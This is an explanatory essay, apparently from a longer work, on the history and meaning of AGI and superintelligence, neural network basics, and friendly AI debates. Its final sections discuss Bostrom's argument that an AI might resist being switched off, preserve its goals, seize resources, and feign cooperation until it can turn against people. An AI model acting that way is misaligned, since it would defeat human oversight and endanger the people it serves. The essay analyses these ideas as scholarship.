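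The origins of the abbreviations ANI and ASI are also unclear. Tim Urban used both in a 2015 essay, but earlier uses may exist. Goertzel's 2011 essay discusses narrow AI as a rival term without shortening it to ANI. This is consistent with people having made up ANI and ASI to match AGI, but it is only slight evidence.

### OpenAI's economic definition

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's definition, it depends on whether machines can replace people at work and doesn't require consciousness. But it excludes systems that only equal humans, which Gubrud's allowed. It also requires a high degree of autonomy, so an AI that gave brilliant advice but needed a person to direct every step might not qualify.

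An economic test is useful because employers and economists already measure work in wages and output. But it has the same ambiguity that Müller and Bostrom noticed in their own definition, because "most" could mean most kinds of job or most of the money people earn. The charter's definition also does not specify whether physical jobs such as plumbing count, and it makes AGI depend on the economy as well as on the machine. If wages for a kind of work collapsed because software could do it cheaply, that work would make up a smaller share of economically valuable work. These details became more important when OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a term in their contract.

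### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of superintelligence is older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The statistician I. J. Good described it in a 1958 lecture at IBM, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought this could lead to utopia or to human extinction, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He therefore treated a machine's aims as separate from its ability four decades before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI.

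In a later version, Good (1962) suggested that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then build one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and one equal to the baby Isaac Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Kottke similarly summarizes how AI is supposed to advance from "village idiot" to Einstein. Both accounts rank minds on a single scale and treat the distance between an ordinary person and a genius as short.

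The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
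5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are a definition and a fact, but the third is ambiguous. It follows that the machine could design better machines than people can, but not that it could design one better than itself, which would have to happen repeatedly for there to be an explosion. Similarly, the world's best bridge designer may not know how to improve on her own best bridge.

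Writers sometimes omit Good's proviso that the machine be docile. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, included it when quoting Good in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report only that the machine would be the last invention humans would ever need. Without the proviso, readers may assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be useful to people whatever its aims.

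### Bostrom's definition and three forms

Good's word "ultraintelligent" gave way to "superintelligent", largely through Bostrom's work. In 1998, Bostrom's definition compared machines with "the best human brains". His definition in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Bostrom quote, requires an intellect to be far better than humans at cognitive tasks "in virtually all domains of interest". Good's definition was similar but required superiority in every intellectual activity.

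El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that writers use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. They say that Bostrom substituted "superintelligence" for Good's term "ultraintelligence", but then list ultraintelligence as a separate category whose crucial feature is the ability to improve its own architecture. Good defined the machine only by how well it performs and inferred that it could improve itself, so putting self-improvement in the definition assumes what his argument is supposed to prove.

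In the 2014 book Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would get through a year of thinking in under an hour.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A scientific community much larger or better organised than today's might qualify.
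- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the difference to the one between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still be unlikely to prove a theorem.

The speed and collective forms of superintelligence make its boundary with AGI less clear. A company that had built a human-level AI could run it on faster computers, or run a million copies together, without making any single copy smarter. Whether this counts as a new stage or as the same AI with more hardware depends on whether one judges a single copy or everything the company is running.

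### Does superintelligence follow from AGI?

The machine in Good's 1965 paper is already far better than any human at everything, so his argument starts with superintelligence. Introductions often use it to explain why superintelligence would follow soon after AGI, but that also requires showing that a machine merely equal to people could begin the process he describes.

Chalmers's 2010 philosophical analysis, *The Singularity*, tries to fill this gap by adding an intermediate level. It uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. Chalmers argues that each would probably lead to the next unless something prevented it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him argue this in a talk and complained, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers had refused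 to define any of the three terms. The published paper does define them by comparison with human intelligence, but that still requires a way to measure a machine's intelligence.

The main objection is that each improvement may be harder to achieve than the last. Good's argument assumes that gains in intelligence bring matching gains in the ability to design intelligent machines, and Chalmers considers this assumption the most promising one to attack. Suppose that one generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, but the next gains only 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising but never get more than about 21% above the starting level. If every generation gained a full 10%, the fiftieth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting machine.

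Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average person's, but he helped to invent the computer. A 10% gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a breakthrough worth much more than 10%. The example shows that returns can be high at one point on the scale, but not that they stay high. Turing also built on the work of earlier mathematicians, so not all of the difference came from his brain.

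Shrinking gains would not rule out superintelligence either. If each gain were nine-tenths of the previous one, rather than half, the limit would be about 2.65 times the starting level instead of 1.21. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether such figures mean anything. Müller and Bostrom warn that it is unclear whether intelligence can be compared along a single dimension.

An intelligence explosion also involves more than superintelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the idea, analyses it as a claim that some quantity, such as the general intelligence of machines, will grow at an accelerating rate and cause a break in human history. Machines could instead become superintelligent slowly, over many decades of ordinary engineering. They might also become superintelligent by thinking faster than people and running in large numbers. Gubrud pointed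 out that a machine with human intelligence would not get tired, could consult databases directly, and could be copied without twenty years of education. He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. This would not require machines to design better machines, although faster thinking would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

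Experts disagreed about how quickly superintelligence would follow general AI. Müller and Bostrom asked them how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Participants at conferences on AGI were the most confident, with a median of 90% within thirty years, compared with 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. Only 31% of those invited took part, and their answers predate today's large language models.

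Gubrud expected AI to develop "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is compatible with this, because the only ability it requires of a machine is skill at designing AI. A system that was superhuman at engineering but poor at comforting a child might begin improving its successors before people agreed to call it an AGI.

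## Neural networks as a way of building AI

"Neural network" refers to how a machine is built, unlike the names for levels of ability. How a network works helps explain why the term is such a poor guide to ability.

### How a network computes

Each unit in a network does a small calculation. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds up the results and one more number, the bias. Finally it passes the total through a function f to get its output. For a unit with two inputs:

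y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the bias and y is the output. In the simplest networks f is a threshold at zero, so y is 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bank vault should open only when two managers turn their keys together. A single unit can compute this rule, which logicians call AND, if both weights are 1 and the bias is −1.5:

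| First key (x₁) | Second key (x₂) | Total (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 (closed) |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 (closed) |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 (closed) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (open) |

Changing only the bias, to −0.5, would make one key enough, and the unit would then compute OR.

A hallway light with a switch at each end needs another rule. The light should be on when one switch or the other is up, but not both. Computer scientists call this "exclusive or", or XOR, and no single unit can compute it. *Limitations & Breakthroughs*, a set of lecture slides, proves this by writing down what each position of the switches requires:

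- Both down, light off: b < 0
- Only the second up, light on: w₂ + b ≥ 0
- Only the first up, light on: w₁ + b ≥ 0
- Both up, light off: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. But the fourth condition makes w₁ + w₂ + b negative, and b is also negative, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b must be negative. The conditions contradict each other, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies them all.

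Three units in two layers can turn the light on only when exactly one switch is up. In the first layer, one unit computes OR and another computes AND. The third unit gives the OR result a weight of 1 and the AND result a weight of −1, and has a bias of −0.5. With one switch up, its total is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light is on. With both up, the total is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and with both down it is 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the light is off in both cases. The first two units are called "hidden" units because they lie between the network's inputs and its output.

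The function f is essential because, without it, the second layer would only add up weighted sums from the first. The result would be another weighted sum, which a single unit could compute.

### How a network learns

A person can choose the weights for a hallway light, but a large network has millions or billions of them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a way for a computer to find them, and developers still train networks with refined versions of it. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error, which depends on how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out how a slight increase in each weight would affect the error, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this many times. In symbols, the change to a weight w is:

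Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w increases, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A unit with one input, no bias and no threshold outputs its weight times its input. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the output is 1. Rumelhart and colleagues measured error as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, so if the right answer is 3, the error is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The error's rate of change with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so raising the weight slightly would reduce the error. If the learning rate ε is 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 0.72.

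Threshold units don't suit this method, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves their output unchanged at 0 or 1. Rumelhart and colleagues used a smooth curve for f instead. The examples also give the right answer only for the whole network, not for the hidden units in the middle. Backpropagation therefore starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each unit's output affected the error.

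In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The trees contained 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a relative. The researchers trained a network on 100 of these facts, going through the set 1,500 times, and it then answered the other four correctly. One hidden unit had come to distinguish English people from Italian ones, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had programmed these categories or included them in the input.

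Learning can also be very slow. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, discusses a network that needed 2,232 repetitions to learn XOR, a rule a programmer could write in one line. He asks whether we should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned "so slowly and laboriously", and suggests studying which tasks suit networks instead of judging networks as a whole.

### From 1943 to 2012

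Neural network theory drew on the brain from the start. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) reasoned that logic could describe the activity of nerve cells because a cell either fires or doesn't. They showed that a net could be designed to match any logical expression that meets certain conditions. But they had no rule for setting the weights by learning, as *From McCulloch-Pitts to Backpropagation* points out in its history of the field.

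The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network whose connections changed with experience. He later proved that if some set of weights would let a perceptron respond correctly to every example, training would find such a set in a finite number of steps. This guarantee doesn't cover a single unit learning XOR, because no such weights exist.

In the summer of 1958, the magazine of Rosenblatt's laboratory introduced the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". The evidence in the article was more modest. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with two sets of 100 units, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify 85% of new squares and circles. He was testing the theory by simulation on an IBM computer, and a working model was due within the next year. He imagined perceptrons translating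 speech and riding on spacecraft, but did not expect practical applications soon.

The newspapers left out most of this caution. The *New York Times* of 13 July 1958 ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Another newspaper chose "Shades of Frankenstein!" In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted a Tulsa headline about a "Frankenstein Monster". The publisher Open Book Collective, describing a history of the perceptron, says that the machine's sponsors and inventor oversold it too. Rosenblatt's own 1958 article supports that judgment, because it also compared the machine with the human mind.

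Rosenblatt also objected to people treating his work as a branch of artificial intelligence. He called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and said his main concern was natural intelligence, although engineers were free to borrow his principles. Many people now use "AI" to mean neural networks, although Rosenblatt was trying to distinguish the two.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. They proved that single-layer perceptrons could not compute XOR, and that some other tasks, such as telling whether a figure is in one piece, would need very large networks. *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) reports that they also conjectured, on what they called an "intuitive" judgment, that extra layers would not remove such limits. Their proofs were sound, but the conjecture turned out to be wrong about what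 multilayer networks could learn. Researchers could easily design a two-layer network for XOR by hand, but they lacked a good way to train one.

Many readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, but said that more than half of the book reported things perceptrons could do. Minsky had not always opposed neural networks, and had helped to build a learning machine based on one in 1951.

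The book was only one reason for the decline. The main competitor to neural networks was symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules that people write, and Berkeley notes that it had more impressive results at the time. One program, STUDENT, solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English. Mikel Olazaran's study of the controversy attributes the official verdict against networks to the growing institutional power of symbolic AI, including its system for allocating resources.

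Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks in the 1980s by making it practical to train hidden layers. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently discovered variants of it. Neural networks still needed much more data and faster computers before they could dominate AI.

The turning point for image recognition came in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes a neural network with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 contest, a variant of this network failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit this result for the rapid adoption of deep learning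 in computer vision.

### Why people confuse the method with ability

Deep Blue played expert chess without a neural network. Neural networks vary widely in what they can do. Language models have thousands of uses, while AlphaFold has a narrow job and the 2012 network could only label pictures. The three units that control the hallway light also form a neural network, but they can do less than a pocket calculator.

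The brain vocabulary hides these differences. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their network had 650,000 "neurons", and a honeybee has roughly a million. The network could not fly, find flowers or return to a hive, as a bee can, so a reader who compared the two numbers might overestimate its intelligence. Its "neurons" were calculations like the one for the bank vault, and it didn't learn in much the same way as a brain either. Rumelhart and colleagues stated that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

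People also hear about neural networks mostly in connection with impressive machines, because nearly all leading AI systems since 2012 have used them. Some explainers describe no other kind of AI. If almost every fast car were electric, people might start to use "electric" to mean "fast", even though golf carts are electric and slow.

A trained program may also be narrow even if the method used to train it is general. Rumelhart and colleagues called backpropagation a "general purpose" procedure because it could train one network on family trees and another on symmetrical patterns, but neither network could do the other's task. In 1988 Papert saw a similar mismatch across the whole field, with both camps looking for a universal mechanism of intelligence while all their successful programs did specific tasks in narrow domains.

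The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough units. It establishes only that suitable weights exist, so reading it as proof that networks can do anything is the same mistake. Training may not find those weights, and the data needed to describe the function may not be available.

### Are networks enough for general intelligence?

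Researchers disagree about whether neural networks could reach AGI by themselves. The dispute combines the questions of whether today's networks would get there with more data and computing power and whether any neural network could. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* places LeCun among those who think current approaches have limits that scale alone cannot overcome. But the alternative he has proposed, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is itself a neural network, so he rejects scaling today's networks as a route to AGI without rejecting neural networks in general.

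François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for reasoning tests, criticized language models in particular. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". A reader who treats "language model", "neural network" and "AI" as synonyms could mistake his criticism for a rejection of all three.

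Supporters of scaling believe that existing networks are already learning something general about intelligence, because they gain a wide range of abilities as they grow. On this view, AGI requires scaling these networks further and gradually improving them. Supporters can also cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument, summarised in *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), that over seventy years, general methods that use more computing power have consistently beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

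That record is a good reason to bet on scale, but it does not prove that scale will be enough. *The Illusion of Replacement* also cites a study of neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some had the symmetries of physics built in, so rotating a molecule rotated the predicted forces with it. These networks kept their advantage over the others as they grew, which suggests that human knowledge can remain useful at large scale. The result is evidence against relying on scale alone, but not against neural networks, since the networks with built-in symmetries were still neural networks.

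An older objection is that thinking requires symbols and rules, which networks lack. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) replies that networks now produce the behaviour that researchers once cited as evidence for symbols in the human mind. The paper acknowledges that clear gaps remain between networks and people, and that networks behave this way only after training on data that symbolic systems generated. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found that structure resembling symbols had emerged inside a range of networks during training. The match was approximate, so the paper does not conclude that a network is simply a symbolic program in another form. But these findings weaken the claim that a network cannot represent symbols unless an engineer builds them in.

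*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) takes the strongest position against networks, arguing that AGI cannot emerge from current kinds "regardless of scale" because their structure is insufficient for genuine understanding. The paper draws partly on Searle's Chinese room argument, which would apply to any computer program, including one made entirely of symbols and rules. Searle's argument also sets no limit on performance, so someone who defines AGI by what a machine can do could accept his conclusion and still expect a network to become AGI.

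Other critics recommend hybrids, which combine networks with symbolic software. *REASON* (2026) reports that hybrids were more accurate than language models of comparable size on tests of reasoning, mathematics and question answering, and that small hybrids matched or beat much larger commercial models. This is evidence that hybrids can be more efficient, but it does not show that networks are unable to do the same tasks. *The Illusion of Replacement* cautions that most demonstrations of hybrids come from researchers who already favour them.

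Case and Danger's symbolic program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. This shows that a machine can solve some of these puzzles without a network, though the best language models score far higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026, according to ARC Prize. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They got a better result by combining their program with a neural one than from either alone.

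Most hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems have a small neural part and work in only one domain, according to *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026). A broader hybrid would need a symbolic system that covered as many subjects as a language model does, which the paper considers intractable. It gives the example of Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s and has paused in recent years. Much everyday knowledge is also hard to write as exact rules. People recognise games easily, for instance, but nobody has found a feature that all games share. Networks handle such loose categories well, so a hybrid's designers have to decide which knowledge to leave to the network and which to write as rules.

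The two sides may also describe the same machine differently. The case for scaling in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* allows a network to use tools and look up information. When a language model writes a program and runs it to check a calculation, the program follows explicit rules, as symbolic AI does. One researcher might call this system a network with a tool, and another a hybrid. Even if it could do everything a person can, they would disagree about whether a neural network alone had been enough.

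## Friendly AI and the independence of goals from ability

Engineers might build a superintelligence from neural networks, written rules or both, and none of these choices would determine its goals. I. J. Good wanted such machines to serve people but didn't explain how to make them do so. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work that out in *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length proposal from the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

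### What Yudkowsky meant by "friendly"

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for a field of study, for an AI that its makers designed to be friendly, and for an AI that actually is friendly. An AI could be designed to be friendly without being so. His informal definition describes an AI that does what people ask as long as this hurts nobody else, and that doesn't cause involuntary pain or death. The word "involuntary" allows for difficult cases, such as a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for one.

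Whether an action is friendly also depends on facts that the programmers may have wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly AI directing traffic would send cars to whichever side is safer, even if its programmers had backed the other one. He therefore proposes that an AI treat its goals as hypotheses about what is friendly, and its programmers' statements as evidence. It would then have no reason to resist correction, because it would treat a correction as more evidence.

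Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since an AI that kept improving would outgrow it. He also wanted the AI's idea of friendliness to be based on what nearly all humans share rather than on its programmers' personal opinions. But people disagree about many things, and many of their wishes are based on mistakes.

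### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that an AI should predict what people would want under four conditions:

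- **If they knew more.** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a much simpler method.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. His volition would not include the murder.
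- **If they had grown up farther together.** The prediction should include how people would influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act where the predictions for different people agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. It would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. It would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Yudkowsky had doubts about these weighting rules before he finished the essay, and wrote that he might abandon the idea in 2005.

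The proposal is indirect because Yudkowsky did not trust anyone to write down the right moral principles. Suppose human motivation has 245 components and programmers copy only ten of them. The AI would ignore the other 235, and might, for example, protect people from every danger by taking away their freedom. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, if the AI predicted that people would not want an AI of this kind at all, it should replace itself with something they would want, or shut down.

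Yudkowsky thought this was easier than giving an AI any chosen goal without a disastrous misunderstanding. For example, programmers who trained an AI to make humans smile might get one that covered the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends the idea only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

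### Two arguments about goals

All this work would be unnecessary if intelligent machines became benevolent by themselves. Bostrom gave two arguments in 2012 for not expecting that. One supports the orthogonality thesis, and concerns final goals, meaning those an agent pursues for their own sake:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. This skill can serve any final goal.
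3. More or less any level of intelligence can therefore go with more or less any final goal.

The first premise is a definition, and much of the argument depends on it. The second is plausible for a skill of that kind, since the same skill in navigation can serve a pirate ship or a hospital ship. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. But he thinks a superintelligence could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal, and that it would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

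The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people use it to support the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair, because showing that something is possible doesn't show how likely it is. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goals may be logically possible without being easy to produce. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to make the thesis more practical by arguing that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. Even that doesn't show which goals developers will produce.

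Bostrom's other argument supports what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis:

1. An AI has a final goal that it can advance by acting in the future.
2. Some things, such as resources, improve the chances of achieving almost any goal of this kind.
3. A sufficiently intelligent AI will probably recognise this.
4. AIs with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

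Bostrom names five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources after making them, so that it could check its count again and again, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. Bostrom also notes that an AI with equally powerful rivals, or without easy ways to expand, might gain little by trying to acquire more.

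If the orthogonality thesis is true, knowing that a machine is superintelligent does not tell us whether its goals are good for people. If the instrumental convergence thesis is also true, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous. It would not have to hate anyone to do harm, since, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom write in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". A machine calculating pi, for example, would have a use for the electricity and materials that people need, and might have reason to stop them from switching it off.

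Good behaviour may not reveal an AI's goals. Bostrom points out that an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could cooperate with people while this helped it calculate more digits, and turn against them when it no longer did. A friendly AI and an unfriendly one might therefore behave the same way for years.

### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

Many people expect a mind far wiser than ours to recognise that destroying humanity is wrong. Yudkowsky once held a similar view. He recalls thinking at sixteen that anyone who wanted a friendly AI only had to build a very powerful self-improving one and send it "cheerily on its way".

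According to Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), this hope can succeed only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and the discovery compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls the combination a "tall order" but does not rule it out.

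Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are inefficient at this, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would have a reason to turn them into something better at feeling pleasure. An AI could therefore be moral without being friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

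Bostrom replies to the objection by separating intelligence from full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever it takes to understand moral truths or be moved by them.

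Häggström treats the matter as one of probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 25% chance that intelligence leads to a morality that protects people, and that the risk of catastrophe is otherwise 20%. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 20%, or 15%. The possibility that a superintelligence will see what is right therefore lowers the risk, but only certainty that it will would remove the risk.

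### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Bostrom's reply works because he defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, but his definition of superintelligence covers virtually every domain of interest, presumably including ethics. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this difference undermines the usual case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity. They set that case out as follows:

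1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore a threat to humanity's existence.

In their view, the first premise is about human general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing. The second premise is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to look for ways to reach a given goal without questioning it. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

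Müller and Cannon test this with an imaginary, much improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. The real AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, the improved program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by killing its opponents. They ask why a machine capable of such thoughts could not also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second.

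Häggström answers that the machine could think all of these things, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. If "important" means "helpful for winning at Go", the claim that something else is more important is false, and an intelligent machine would reject it. If the word refers to an objective standard, the machine might accept the claim and still not care, just as a fraudster can understand that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

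According to Häggström, an AI would also judge any new goal by its present one. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would usually reject another goal because adopting it would not lead to more paperclips. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The first AI would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

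This answers the charge of arbitrariness, since Häggström doesn't have to forbid the machine any thought. It is less clear that a real superintelligence would judge every new goal by its present one. People don't always do so. Bostrom mentions adults who don't yet care about children but decide to have a child, expecting to love it later. Häggström attributes such flexibility to humans being confused about their final goals. But an AI that learned its goals from large amounts of data might be confused in the same way, and its goals could then drift towards bad ones as easily as good ones.

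Müller and Cannon consider a similar repair, in which an AI has moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They reply that this is a substantial new assumption that needs its own defence. The dispute therefore depends on whether moral knowledge must motivate anyone who has it, a question philosophers had not settled for human beings either. Although Müller and Cannon deny that the standard argument is sound, they accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

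### Is friendliness too vague to specify?

In The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Keiper and Schulman argue that even if developers could give an AI any goal they liked, they might be unable to say what friendliness requires. They test Yudkowsky's informal definition on a robot babysitter. A child asks for ice cream, which causes no involuntary pain or death, so the robot should apparently provide it. But too much sugar and fat is bad for children, too little fat is also bad, and this child may be very sad. To be certain of acting well, the robot would need answers to open questions in medicine, psychology and parenting.

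In a harder case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can intervene only by shooting the gunman. Somebody may die involuntarily whatever the robot does, so a rule against causing or allowing involuntary deaths cannot guide it. The gunman might also be a police officer, or the intended victim a threat to others. Keiper and Schulman conclude that nobody could guarantee ethical behaviour in robots without first solving all of ethics.

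This is a good objection to a short list of rules, but Yudkowsky rejected such lists too. His 2004 proposal was for the AI to work out what people would want in each situation, and the essay in *The New Atlantis* does not discuss it. A definition can also be useful without settling every case. Yudkowsky estimated that at least 95% of people would agree that an AI is unfriendly if it exterminates humanity to solve a mathematical problem. Similarly, parents hire babysitters who have not resolved every ethical question. The objection shows that perfect friendliness may be impossible to guarantee, but an AI might still reliably avoid the worst outcomes.

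Extrapolated volition still requires someone to specify what it means to predict a wiser version of Fred, and different ways of educating him might produce people with different values. Yudkowsky wanted an early friendly AI to stop and call a programmer when its predictions became too uncertain. That is sensible when there is time, but the robot facing the gunman has only a split second to act.

Keiper and Schulman also write that a being without longings like ours "cannot be our friend". This may be true of friendship, but a machine does not need such longings to be friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. It could protect someone's interests without longing for anything, as a smoke alarm does on a smaller scale.

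### From friendly AI to alignment

The vocabulary shifted from "friendliness" to "alignment", though much of the problem stayed the same. In 2004 Yudkowsky presented coherent extrapolated volition as a theory of friendliness, whereas Arbital's later summary calls it an "alignment target". By 2021 Häggström was describing AI alignment as a growing research field. "Alignment" probably spread partly because it suits existing products. Yudkowsky's term applied only to systems able to make real-world plans, but a developer can ask whether even a simple chatbot does what its makers intended. "Alignment" is also less likely than "friendliness" to be mistaken for politeness.

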